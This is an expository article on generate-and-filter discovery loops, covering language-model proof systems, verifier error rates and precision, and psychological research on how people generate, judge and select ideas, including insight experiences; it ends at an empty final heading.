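# Generate-and-filter discovery loops and how they fail

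## The loop, its parts and its two kinds of error

A generate-and-filter loop is a method for finding good ideas by producing many and testing each one. A generator, which may be a person, a language model or an ordinary program, proposes candidates such as ideas, proofs, programs, chemical compounds or hypotheses. A filter then accepts or rejects each candidate. The filter can be a proof checker, a set of software tests, a numerical score, a second model acting as judge, or a person reading down a list. The loop keeps the accepted candidates, and in many versions the generator builds new ones from them.

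*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a current example, Rethlas, an open-source system in which two language-model agents run the loop. One agent writes a candidate proof as a series of lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove the final theorem. The other referees the proof without seeing how the first agent arrived at it, and returns a list of errors, gaps and suggested repairs. The first agent then revises the proof, and they repeat the process until the referee finds no gaps and no critical errors.

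A larger system, Danus, adds the feedback step. It stores every accepted statement in a shared graph of facts that other agents build on. In one run of about five days, the graph grew to 3,157 accepted facts, of which the final proof needed 499. Storage makes the filter's mistakes more damaging, because a false lemma can support dozens of later ones. Liu writes that a weak verifier "ruins the run" for this reason. Danus can revoke a fact and everything that depends on it, but only after the error is found.

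### From blind variation to language models

The American psychologist Donald Campbell gave the loop its classic statement in 1960, calling it "blind variation and selective retention". He claimed that the process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge" (quoted in a chapter on *Universal Selection Theory*).

In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) now defines a candidate as blind to the degree that its creator does not know beforehand how useful it will be. The word is easily misread as "random", a misreading Simonton admits to having spread. A chemist who tests catalysts in alphabetical order is searching blindly, but the order is not random.

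Simonton builds the definition into a formula for the creativity of an idea:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the initial probability of generating the idea, u is its eventual usefulness, and v is the creator's prior knowledge of that usefulness, all between 0 and 1. An unlikely and useful idea backed by an informed hunch (p = 0.1, u = 0.9, v = 0.5) scores about 0.41. If the creator already fully knows an idea's usefulness (v = 1), the idea is routine and scores zero.

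Critics object that experts' ideas are guided rather than blind, and that the theory is true by definition. Simonton can answer the first objection, since v comes in degrees and an idea can be half guided and still somewhat creative. The second objection is stronger, because the need for a test now follows from how Simonton defines creativity. The objections leave only the modest claim that someone who cannot tell beforehand whether an idea will work has to test it, and should expect most such ideas to fail.

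Users of the internet forum LessWrong call the same scheme "babble and prune", after posts that a writer called alkjash began in January 2018. The forum's summary page, *Babble and Prune*, treats generating and judging as separate skills and warns that people can judge ideas too early and too harshly, or never examine them. Psychologists describe generating and judging in their twofold model of creativity.

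Genetic algorithms, which vary and recombine candidate solutions and keep the best, resemble Campbell's scheme, though Simonton notes that Campbell did not inspire them. Newer systems use a language model as the generator. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve pair the model with a program that scores each candidate by a fixed rule, which *Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) calls a hard evaluator. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei describes a typical AlphaEvolve problem, which is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. A program can measure any proposed arrangement in an instant.

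### The day-dreaming loop

*LLM Daydreaming*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, proposes a "day-dreaming loop" that has no set problem and would run in the background, much as stray thoughts come to a person at rest. A program draws two concepts at random from a store, and a language model looks for a non-obvious link between them, such as an analogy or a research question. A critic model scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Results that score well enough go back into the store, where later draws can pair them with other entries.

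Returning results to the store gives the loop more combinations to try. A store of 1,000 concepts contains 499,500 possible pairs, and each new entry adds about 1,000 more. Storing results also lets the loop reach combinations of three or four concepts while handling only two at a time. Gwern expects almost all pairs to produce nothing useful, and guesses that this wasted work, a "daydreaming tax", could make a model up to twenty times as expensive to use.

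Gwern offered the loop as an answer to the puzzle of why language models knew an enormous amount yet had produced no genuine breakthrough. That premise no longer holds. In May 2026, by Liu's chronology, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July L. Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with Claude and released in the machine-checkable language Lean. But people had posed all three problems long before, and Gwern wanted day-dreaming to find connections that nobody would think to ask about. These results are weak evidence about whether it can.

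Attempts to build such loops have had mixed results. In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, the programmer Goedecke reports that models at first drew vague connections between random ideas, such as touch screens that somehow exploit the networked nature of fungi. Goedecke then restricted the ideas to mechanisms and set a specific problem in a familiar field, having often been unable to tell good ideas from bad ones in other fields. This version produced a few ideas that seemed new and promising. *ReMIND* (2026) describes a system with separate "dream" and "judge" modules, which produced high-quality ideas in only some runs.

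Ono Filho tested the parts of a related loop by comparing 24 conditions on three fairly small models that only continue text. The judge inside the loop did not measurably make the writing more surprising or better connected. A much cruder technique, inserting a sentence on a new subject every few hundred words, did help. Ono Filho then tried these interruptions on bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible, where a program can score each proposed method exactly. With the interruptions, the models produced three to four times as many valid, distinct methods, but the best was no better than without them.

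### Why judging can be easier than producing

Telling a good candidate from a bad one often takes far less skill and effort than making a good one, which is why it can make sense to generate a thousand candidates and filter them. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in moments.

Wei also lists cases where the advantage disappears or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years even though proposing one takes seconds. Preparation sometimes makes checking easier. Once somebody has written thorough test cases for a programming problem, checking another solution takes almost no effort.

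Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three forms of the advantage:

- **Computational.** Here the background is the P versus NP question, still open, which asks whether a computer can also quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.
- **Factual.** Recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it.
- **Aesthetic.** Readers can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write it, although nobody can measure the quality objectively.

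Davidson and colleagues studied the factual form by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it unprompted. When the researchers retrained them on a changed version of a fact, the models stated only the new answer but still accepted the old one as true, which is a weakness in a filter.

Older work gives reasons to doubt that the advantage always holds. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argued that AI models, unlike people, are better at producing work than at understanding it. In one of its examples, GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found almost no benefit from self-checking in small models such as Llama-2 7B, even on tasks where they produced a fair number of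 right answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training models to produce better answers did not improve their ability to check their own work.

### Accepting the bad and rejecting the good

A filter can accept a bad candidate or reject a good one. The terms for how often it does each are easiest to follow with a numerical example.

Take a batch of 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are good. The base rate, the share that is good before any filtering, is 5%. The true acceptance rate is the share of the 50 good candidates that the filter accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of the 950 bad ones that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are good. Writing b for the base rate, t for the true acceptance rate and f for the false acceptance rate:

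precision = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

When b is small, bad candidates outnumber good ones by so much that even with a modest f, most of the candidates that pass the filter are bad. The filter raises precision above the base rate only if t is larger than f.

Coverage is the probability that the generator produces at least one good candidate. If each candidate independently has a 5% chance of being good, coverage is about 64% for 20 candidates and over 99% for 100. Coverage describes only the generator, so even when coverage is high, the filter still has to pick out any good candidates.

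Suppose the filter scores each candidate and accepts everything above a threshold, so raising the threshold makes the filter stricter. Bad candidates' scores average 0 and good candidates' average 1. Both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap heavily. The first three rows of the table show the effect of raising the threshold.

| Typical score of a good candidate | Threshold | Good kept, of 50 | Bad kept, of 950 | Precision |
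|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 35 (69%) | 293 (31%) | 11% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 15 (31%) | 63 (7%) | 20% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 (7%) | 6 (0.6%) | 36% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 35 (69%) | 6 (0.6%) | 85% |

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 2.5 more than triples precision. It also discards 47 of the 50 good candidates, and nearly two-thirds of the candidates that remain are still bad. A higher threshold would raise precision further, but at 3.5 the filter would keep, on average, less than one good candidate per batch.

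The bottom row keeps the threshold at 2.5 but changes the filter's discernment, which is how well it separates good candidates from bad at any threshold. Good candidates now score around 3, so 35 of them get through, along with the same six bad ones. Raising the threshold can't substitute for better discernment, because it reduces false acceptances only by also rejecting more good candidates.

Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. False acceptances are harmful when an expert must read every survivor, or when survivors feed the next round, as in Danus. False rejections are harmful when good candidates are rare. If the batch held a single good candidate, the strict filter in the third row would discard it fourteen times out of fifteen.

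Real filters make both kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect verifiers, cites a language-model judge that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a standard set of mathematics problems. Another model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. We can't rank the two models from these figures, because the tests differed and the wrong answers given to AceMath were artificial corruptions.

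Some filters remove very few errors. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps from leading models' solutions to competition problems and judged 58% of the steps correct. Twenty-nine models then graded the same steps, and the weaker ones passed nearly everything. The scores for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the steps it accepted would have raised the share of correct steps from 58% to about 60%.

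Discernment also depends on what the filter judges. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a generator's strength affects how easily a verifier detects the generator's errors, and that a larger verifier sometimes brings no benefit when the generator is strong.

To compare the discernment of two filters, a tester therefore has to hold one of the errors fixed. Liu reports such a comparison on the Hard2Verify solutions, with each method allowed to wrongly reject at most 5% of the valid ones. All the methods used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, as the judge. A single judgement caught 54.4% of the invalid solutions, and a vote among 16 judgements caught 69.2%. OSVerify, in which one agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real, caught 84.7%. These percentages are rough, because the set contains only 37 valid solutions and the limit therefore allows only one wrong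 rejection. On a harder set, drawn from research mathematics, a single judgement could stay within the limit only by accepting every solution, while OSVerify caught 58.0% of the invalid ones.

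## Strict and lenient filtering in human idea generation

A person thinking up ideas both generates and filters them, and drops many before saying or writing them. Researchers can't see the dropped ideas, so they can't directly count how many were good. Some instead ask people to judge other people's ideas, and check whether lenient judges also produce more ideas of their own. Others give people a list of ideas, or let them write their own list, and see which ideas they pick.

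### The twofold model

The twofold model of creativity describes thinking as a cycle of generation and evaluation. A person generates an idea by calling up associations and combining them in unusual ways, then evaluates whether it is new and appropriate, and either drops it or reworks it. *The twofold model of creativity* (2019), a review of brain-imaging research, splits evaluation into valuation, monitoring and selection. On this account, people reject ideas for being too ordinary as well as too strange.

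In *Expertise in Musical Improvisation and Creativity*, Kleinmintz, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) place evaluation on a continuum from lenient to strict. They propose that a strict evaluator rejects unusual ideas that a lenient one would develop, and does so through inhibition, the mental suppression of a response. If they are right, strictness also removes half-formed ideas that the person would have built on in the next round, so some better ideas never come up. This loss is hard to observe because a short list may come from someone who thought of few ideas or from someone who thought of many and withheld most of them.

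The advice to hold back judgement is older than the model. Alex Osborn, an advertising man, popularised brainstorming in the 1950s on the theory that people naturally censor their ideas. *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005), a doctoral dissertation on how people choose among brainstormed ideas, sets out Osborn's four rules. People should produce as many ideas as possible, criticise none of them, welcome strange ones, and combine and improve existing ones. Osborn expected a longer list to contain more good ideas and so lead people to choose better ones.

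### Improvising musicians

Kleinmintz and colleagues thought that practicing improvisation might loosen the filter, since an improviser has to commit to each phrase in real time. They compared 36 musicians who improvised for about eight hours a week, 40 musicians who hardly improvised, and 37 people with no musical training.

All participants listed unusual uses for five everyday objects, such as a shoe and a stapler, and turned a page of blank circles into as many different drawings as they could. The researchers measured fluency by counting the ideas and originality by scoring how rare they were. A use for an object earned two points if fewer than 3% of an earlier sample had thought of it, one point if 3% to 5% had, and no points if more than 5% had.

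To measure leniency, the researchers showed each participant 45 uses that other people had proposed, some rare and some common. Participants rated how deviant each use seemed on a five-point scale. The researchers took low deviance ratings for the rare uses as a sign of lenient evaluation.

After adjustment for age, education and intelligence-test scores, the improvisers scored 1.18 points higher on originality than the other musicians and 0.82 points higher than the non-musicians, on a scale where one point is roughly a standard deviation. They also produced more ideas than the other musicians, but not reliably more than the non-musicians. In the rating task, they judged the rare ideas about half a point less deviant than the non-musicians did and about a third of a point less deviant than the other musicians did, though the second difference was of borderline statistical significance.

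The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether one measured quantity could account for the link between two others. Among the musicians, each extra weekly hour of improvisation was associated with a deviance rating 0.03 points lower, and each point lower on the deviance rating was associated with an originality score 0.55 higher. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.016 per hour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.044. The result for fluency was almost the same. Years of improvising experience had no such link with the ratings.

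All of these results are correlational. Nobody assigned the musicians to practise improvisation, and tolerant people may be drawn to it. Participants also rated other people's ideas after listing their own uses for objects, and someone who has just thought of a dozen odd uses for a stapler may find a stranger's odd uses less strange. Producing ideas may therefore have made people lenient, rather than leniency helping them produce ideas. The confidence interval also comes so close to zero that a slightly different sample might not have shown the effect.

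The deviance rating also may not measure a threshold. A person with a lower threshold should accept all ideas more readily, but the groups differed reliably only on the rare ones. The common ideas, however, may have had little room to be rated any less deviant. The rating can't measure discernment, because the researchers sorted the 45 uses by rarity and not by quality. A lenient rater could have been accepting good ideas, bad ones or both. A test of discernment would need ideas of known quality and a count of how many good and bad ones each person accepted.

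The originality scores have a similar limitation, because rare uses score points whether or not they would work. The points also appear to have been added up over each person's whole list, so listing more uses could have raised a score by itself. Kleinmintz and colleagues cite a long-term study of artists in which such scores did not predict later success.

### Israel, South Korea and Japan

*A dual process model of generation and evaluation* (2019) applies the same reasoning to culture, hypothesizing that people in East Asian cultures evaluate their ideas more strictly than people in Western cultures and therefore suppress more of the unusual ones.

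In the first of the paper's three studies, Israelis scored higher than South Koreans and Japanese on divergent thinking, the ability to give many different answers to an open question, and judged other people's ideas less strictly. In the third study, Israelis and Japanese judged their own ideas. The Israelis again scored higher and judged more leniently. People may have other reasons to go easy on their own ideas, so it matters that the first study found the same pattern with other people's ideas. Both studies compare populations that also differ in schooling, language and much else, so neither can establish that strictness caused the lower scores.

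The second study was an experiment that used cultural priming, in which cues bring one culture or another to mind before a task. Western cues led to more lenient evaluation than Eastern cues did, whatever culture the participants came from. This is good evidence that a person's strictness can shift with the situation. However, the twofold model also requires that more lenient judgement lead to more or better ideas, which this effect on judgement does not show.

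Rarity is especially hard to use as a measure when comparing cultures. *A Multifaceted Approach to Measure Creativity across Cultures* notes that East Asian cultures tend to discourage originality, which standard tests mainly reward. When South Korean and Israeli students took the circle-drawing test, the researchers scored the drawings for holism, or attention to context, as well as divergent thinking. The Israelis scored higher on divergent thinking, while the Koreans took a more holistic approach. A lower originality score can therefore reflect a different idea of what makes an answer good rather than a loss of good ideas.

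### Does holding back judgement produce better ideas?

Experiments show fairly clearly that groups produce fewer ideas when they have reason to worry about evaluation. In *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation*, such groups produced 21 ideas on average, and groups without that worry produced 33. The effect is large, but fearing other people's opinions is different from applying a strict threshold to one's own ideas. Members of the worried groups may well have thought of the missing ideas and decided not to share them.

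The experiments conflict on quality. Rietzschel cites work by Bartis, Szymanski and Harkins (1988) in which deferring judgement raised the average quality of people's ideas. Hao, Ku and colleagues (2016), in *Reflection enhances creativity*, found that pausing to judge ideas could help.

In their experiment, 20 students each thought of unusual uses for 20 everyday objects. They spent 16 seconds on each object and reported their most original idea. For half of the objects, they then spent 30 seconds considering how original their ideas had been. For the other half, they spent the 30 seconds listing typical features of something unrelated, such as a basketball. In both conditions, they then returned to the object for another 16 seconds and reported a new idea. Five raters scored the ideas for originality from 1 to 5. First-round ideas scored about the same in both conditions (2.65 and 2.58).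 Second-round ideas averaged 2.87 after reflection and 2.61 after the distraction.

Hao and colleagues had assured the students that nobody would compare their ideas with an objective standard or with anyone else's ideas. They point out that originality fell in earlier experiments, where people expected to measure themselves against an outside standard. This difference would explain the conflicting results if anxiety about the verdict, and not judging itself, reduces originality.

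There are other explanations for the gain. Reflecting on their ideas gave students another half-minute to think about the same object, which the distraction prevented. And because students reported only their most original idea from each round, they may have thought of the same ideas as before and become better at picking one. In that case, their discernment would have improved while their threshold and idea generation stayed the same.

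Judgement during a search can also change where a person looks next. *How minimal executive feedback influences creative idea generation* deals with fixation, the tendency to stay with the most obvious kind of solution. What the feedback rewards matters more here than how strict it is. People produced more ideas outside the fixation when feedback favoured them, and went back towards obvious ideas when it favoured those instead.

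Results on inhibition, the mechanism that Kleinmintz and colleagues proposed, also fit the model poorly. In *Assessing the role of attentional inhibition and cognitive flexibility*, people who were better at shutting out distracting information came up with uses for objects that were more original, but not more numerous. The researchers suggest that this ability helps people set aside irrelevant material while they evaluate. The finding doesn't refute the model, because ignoring a distraction is a different task from suppressing one's own idea, but it makes it risky to assume that less inhibition means more creativity.

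The best-supported benefit of lenient judgement is therefore that people express more ideas. The evidence linking it to rarer ideas is mainly correlational, and there is no consistent evidence that it makes ideas better.

### Judging while generating

Osborn's rule against criticism assumes that people can postpone evaluation. Valtulina and de Rooij (2019), in *The Predictive Creative Mind*, examined how much people evaluate anyway. They asked 57 students to devise an advertising campaign for a "smart" backpack. The students wrote down associations with the product, then selected and combined them into ideas, and reported their reasons for each step.

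Those reasons contained many predictions and evaluations. Students would pick a concept because it looked promising, and change to another when the resulting ideas disappointed them. How often they reported such judgements was also related to how many ideas they produced. This counts against the view that human idea generation is wholly blind in Campbell's sense. But the method may exaggerate how much students judged, because asking people why they did something invites them to supply a reason.

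Palermo (2023) observed 24 people at work and found that those who switched more often between generating, evaluating and carrying out their ideas had higher creativity scores. This is some evidence that switching helps, but the sample was small and the study did not manipulate how often people switched. It could equally be that people with promising ideas have more to switch between.

Sowden, Pringle and Gabora (2014) compared theories of creativity with dual-process theories, which divide thought into rapid, automatic processes and effortful, controlled ones. They concluded that generating and evaluating ideas each involve both kinds of process. Telling people to stop thinking carefully is therefore a different intervention from telling them to judge ideas leniently.

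Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, directly tested separating idea generation from selection. Their 138 students, in teams of three, proposed ways to improve psychology teaching at their university and then chose their best ideas. Some teams talked together. In the others, known as nominal groups, each member worked alone and the researchers pooled the ideas afterwards. Half the teams received generation and selection as two separate tasks, and half received both sets of instructions at the start as a single task.

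Knowing from the start that they would have to choose did not inhibit the people working alone. Their teams wrote about 68 ideas in the single task and 46 in the separate tasks. Part of the increase came from spending longer on the single task, but their rate per minute did not fall. The teams that talked together slowed from 1.34 ideas a minute in the separate tasks to 0.78 in the single task. Video recordings showed that every team in the single-task condition finished its list before starting to choose, so the slower teams were not stopping to select. Rietzschel expected this slowdown, partly because members would fear one another's judgment and partly because they would spend more time explaining ideas while the others waited to speak.

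### More ideas without better choices

In the same experiment, the nominal groups produced an average of 57 ideas across both conditions, and the talking groups 27. A trained rater scored each idea from 1 to 5 for originality and for feasibility, and the researchers counted an idea as good if it was above average on both. The nominal groups had 13 good ideas and the talking groups 4.

This advantage disappeared when people chose their favourite ideas. The favourites did not differ in quality between the two kinds of group, and neither set was significantly better than the average idea the same people had produced. In nominal groups, for example, the average originality of all ideas was 1.56, and the favourites scored about 1.5. Across all the groups, the number of good ideas available had almost no correlation with the originality of the ones chosen (r = 0.02). The participants were still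 satisfied with their selections.

These people accepted good and bad ideas at about the same rate, so the extra ideas raised coverage but not precision.

One weakness of the design is that members of nominal groups chose only from their own ideas, about 19 each, and not from the pooled list, so individuals in the most productive teams did not have more ideas to choose from. Rietzschel describes two earlier experiments in which participants did see the pooled ideas. Putman and Paulus (2003) found that nominal groups then chose more original ideas than talking groups did, while Faure (2004) found no difference in the quality of the choices. In a later paper, *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe still hold that people who produce more ideas also produce more good ones, but do not select better ones.

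If people choose ideas from a list at random, raising the list's average quality should help more than lengthening it. Setting narrower topics may be one way to raise it. In three further experiments, Rietzschel found that people who produced many ideas within one part of a problem also had more original ideas in that part.

### Loosening the first cut

One explanation for the poor choices is that people filter too strictly too early. They may form favourites while brainstorming, then skim the list for those and never reconsider the rest. Rietzschel tested this with 55 students, who wrote ideas for 15 minutes and then chose one. Some first marked the ideas that deserved further consideration, others first crossed out those that did not, and the rest chose directly.

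Crossing out is the more lenient procedure, because an idea survives unless the student finds something against it. It left an average of 10 ideas, compared with about 6 after marking, but the final choices were no better. Under every procedure, the chosen idea was not significantly more original or feasible than the student's average idea, and students were equally confident that they had picked their best. With only about nine students in each of the six conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is what one would expect if the students' difficulty lay in the final choice, since a lenient first cut can keep a good idea but doesn't help the student recognize it among the others.

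The researchers also told half of these students to choose an idea that was both original and feasible. These students said they had cared more about originality than the others did, but they chose no better. A smaller experiment, in which 30 students chose from other people's lists, gave the same result.

### What people mean by the best idea

In the next experiment, Rietzschel changed the wording of the instructions. Each of 85 students chose four ideas from the same list of 50 for improving their teaching. Half had to choose the "best" ideas and half the "most creative" ones. Two raters had already scored every idea from 1 to 5.

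| Ideas | Average originality | Average feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 on the list | 2.18 | 2.94 |
| Chosen as "best" | 1.96 | 3.00 |
| Chosen as "most creative" | 2.78 | 2.79 |

Students told to pick the best ideas chose ones that were less original than the list as a whole, while those told to pick creative ideas chose ones that were clearly more original. Everyone had to choose exactly four, so no one could be stricter or more lenient than anyone else. The instruction changed the criterion students used to rank the ideas.

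The students could recognise originality. Each also rated all 50 ideas, and their average ratings agreed closely with the trained raters' (an intraclass correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). Averaging over 85 people cancels out individual mistakes, so a single student may have been much less accurate. But the instruction could hardly have changed the students' choices so much if individuals could not tell original ideas from ordinary ones.

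By default, the students did not want originality. The harder they tried to choose the best ideas, the harder they tried to choose feasible ideas (r = 0.64) and ideas they wanted to see adopted (r = 0.70), and the less they tried to choose original ones (r = −0.40). This may be sensible filtering for a student who wants the department to improve its lectures, though a researcher who defines quality as originality plus feasibility will score it as poor discernment.

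The instruction to choose creative ideas did not lead students to pick ideas that were both original and feasible. Among students who rated the list before choosing, those told to look for creative ideas chose less feasible ones than those told to look for the best (2.73 against 3.13). This difference did not appear among students who chose before rating. Rietzschel suspects that people see originality and feasibility as opposites, and so don't know how to follow an instruction to look for both. Students given the creativity instruction were also less satisfied with their choices, which suggests that they were following somebody else's criterion.

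### Choosing by intuition

Later experiments asked for this combination and had more success. Wronska (2020), in *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here's a way to overcome this*, describes two by Yuxi Zhu and colleagues at Radboud University. Participants read 18 expert-rated ideas for encouraging train travel and picked the six they thought most creative. All knew that a creative idea had to be both original and useful. Half were asked to go by intuition and half to analyse the ideas carefully.

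The intuitive group chose ideas that were more creative and original, and no less useful. They also picked more of the ideas that the researchers had designed to be high on both qualities. The deliberating group's choices were more useful than the average idea on the list, but no more creative or original.

Because everyone again had to choose six ideas, a difference in threshold can't explain the result. The intuitive group may have been better at telling good ideas from bad, since its choices were more original without being less useful. Deliberation could also have changed the criterion people used. Wronska suggests that analysis draws attention to what might go wrong in practice, which counts against original ideas in particular. The experiments can't show whether intuition helped or analysis hurt, because no group chose in its usual way. Rietzschel's students, who weren't told to use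 either method, chose at about chance, much as the deliberating group did for originality. This hints that intuition helped, though the tasks were different.

Ritter et al. (2012) also found a benefit in selection. Their participants listed ideas immediately, after conscious thought, or after a distraction, during which the researchers assumed unconscious thought would continue. The conscious-thought and distraction groups did about equally well at producing ideas, but people in the distraction group were better at selecting their most creative one.

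### Judging an idea before it is finished

Rough ideas pose a different problem, because the person has to judge what an idea could become. Justin Berg of Stanford's business school studied this in five experiments, which Walsh (2019) summarises. Participants typically thought of three solutions to a task, such as inventing a piece of fitness equipment. They ranked them by promise and then developed one. Separate samples of experts and consumers rated the finished ideas.

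The ideas participants had ranked first tended to turn out the most creative when there was little time to develop them, but with more time the ideas ranked second tended to do better. Each person developed only one idea, so this result is about averages and doesn't mean that any particular person should discard a first choice. Berg also asked for only three or four ideas, and expects that in a longer list the most promising one may be anywhere in the top half.

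Berg concludes that people are "not terrible" at identifying their best early idea, but that they tend to undervalue abstract ideas. Independent raters judged the ideas people ranked second to be more abstract than the ones they ranked first. The merits of an abstract idea may be harder to see early on because it has less detail than a concrete one. Berg reduced the error by having people ask why an idea was good instead of how it was good, which encourages abstract thinking. *The Role of Abstraction* reports that thinking more abstractly can also help adolescents select better ideas for social problems.

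Asking why an idea is good improves discernment. Berg also advises developing two ideas, one safe and one risky, when time and money allow, and starting with the risky one. This lowers the threshold for pursuing an idea. Developing each additional idea takes more time and money, but it protects against a ranking error that the person can't detect at the time.

### Recognising one's own most creative idea

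People struggle to judge their own finished ideas even when they have only a few. Puente-Díaz and Cavazos-Arroyo (2025), in *Generating More Ideas Makes Me Feel Better*, asked people for either one or three original and effective ideas for a new business. Single ideas scored higher on originality than the first of three, but the best of three scored higher than single ideas on both originality and effectiveness. Producing more ideas therefore raised quality, provided that somebody else identified the best one. When people who had produced three ideas chose their most creative, they did not recognise how good their best idea was.

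The order of the ideas may explain part of this. Later ideas were more original but less effective, and the paper's full title includes the phrase "Yet I Still Like My First Idea". Someone who prefers their first idea to their third may not notice that the third is more original, which would be poor discernment, or may give more weight to effectiveness. People asked to choose their "most creative" idea have to decide for themselves how much weight to give each quality.

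In the first of two studies in *Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity* (Skurnik and Kenett, 2026), 236 people proposed solutions to everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a friend's misconduct at work. They rated their own solutions for originality on five dilemmas and for usefulness on five others. These ratings often diverged from the scores of a language model trained on expert ratings. The model is itself an imperfect filter, although its scores correlate fairly strongly with human ratings (0.79 for originality and 0.83 for quality).

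Evidence of this kind is hard to combine because the tasks differ so much. *A Systematic Review of Creativity Evaluation and Creativity Selection Measurement Tasks* (2024) found no agreement on how to measure performance. It separates evaluation (assessing ideas against a standard) from selection (deciding whether or not to pursue them). The two can differ widely, as when Rietzschel's students rated originality well but then chose against original ideas.

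People also seem unable to predict reliably how original their ideas will be. In *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking*, participants could predict before they began how many ideas they would have and how varied those ideas would be, but not how original. The researchers suggest that people have usable cues about how easily ideas will come to them, but few about whether an idea will be unusual.

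## The feeling of insight as a test of truth

Some ideas come to mind with a sudden conviction that they are right. Psychologists call this feeling the Aha experience, and several think people use it as a filter, accepting ideas that come with it more readily than ideas they have worked out step by step. On laboratory puzzles, answers that come with the feeling are more often correct than answers that come without it. But experimenters can also induce the feeling alongside wrong answers, and people can transfer it to unrelated claims.

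### What the feeling consists of

*How Difficult Was It?* (Moroshkina, Savina and colleagues, 2022) describes the Aha experience as a mixture of suddenness, surprise, pleasure and certainty that the solution is correct. It often accompanies a change in how a person sees the problem, such as noticing that a word in a riddle has a second meaning. The paper also cites measurements made during problem solving, in which the feeling arose before people had put the solution into words or checked it, so it is more than the satisfaction of having confirmed an answer.

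Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, examined how much each component of the Aha experience matters. They showed 70 students short films of 37 magic tricks and asked them to work out how the magician did each one. After each solution, the students rated the strength of their Aha from 0 to 100, then rated the moment for pleasure, surprise, suddenness, relief and certainty. Pleasure had the closest link with the Aha (r = 0.66), followed by certainty (0.58) and suddenness (0.49). Surprise had almost no link (0.07), although many definitions include it.

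### Why people might rely on it

Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) proposed that the feeling of insight is a quick substitute for a slow review of the evidence. They call this mental rule of thumb the Eureka heuristic. On their account, much of problem solving happens outside awareness, and the feeling arises when this process produces an idea that fits what the person already knows. The person can then act on the idea without knowing how they reached it. As McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Aha! Glow*, the heuristic can only be as good as this background knowledge. Someone who has absorbed false information should have insights that agree with it.

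Another account links the feeling to unexpected ease. Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024), in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, gave 160 people rebus puzzles, in which the layout of letters and symbols stands for a common expression. People rated each puzzle's difficulty after five seconds and again after solving it. Their difficulty ratings fell more when they felt a stronger Aha.

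The two accounts are compatible, because an idea that fits a person's knowledge will probably also come easily. But an idea can also come easily for reasons unrelated to its truth. In *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*, Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Topolinski and Reber showed people a problem and then, after a shorter or longer wait, a solution. Solutions that appeared sooner seemed truer.

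### Answers reached by insight are more often right

The main evidence for the heuristic comes from timed puzzles. Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, used four kinds. In one, people saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and looked for a fourth that forms a compound with each ("apple"). They had 15 or 16 seconds per puzzle, and after answering they reported whether the solution had come through insight or deliberate analysis. Otto gives the accuracy rates in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*, an article from Drexel University, where one of the researchers works. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* (2021) also compared the accuracy of insight and analytic solutions, with more than 400 people and three word tasks in which one answer has to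 satisfy several clues.

| Puzzle | Source of figures | Insight answers correct | Analytic answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | Otto | 94% | 78% |
| Visual puzzles | Otto | 78% | 42% |
| Three-word compounds | *Cognitive Underpinnings* | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond | *Cognitive Underpinnings* | 38% | 19% |
| LocBond | *Cognitive Underpinnings* | 63% | 34% |

These percentages are precisions, so they leave out puzzles that people did not answer. Insight has the higher precision in every row, but the level varies widely. On TriBond, an answer reached by insight was twice as likely to be right as one reached by analysis, but was still wrong more often than not.

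The advantage also appears outside puzzles designed to produce insight. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* (2016) found a link between Aha ratings and accuracy on ordinary analytic problems. However, *Insight with stumpers* (Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2022) mentions that other researchers failed to find this link on a set of visual and spatial puzzles.

### A better filter or a stricter one?

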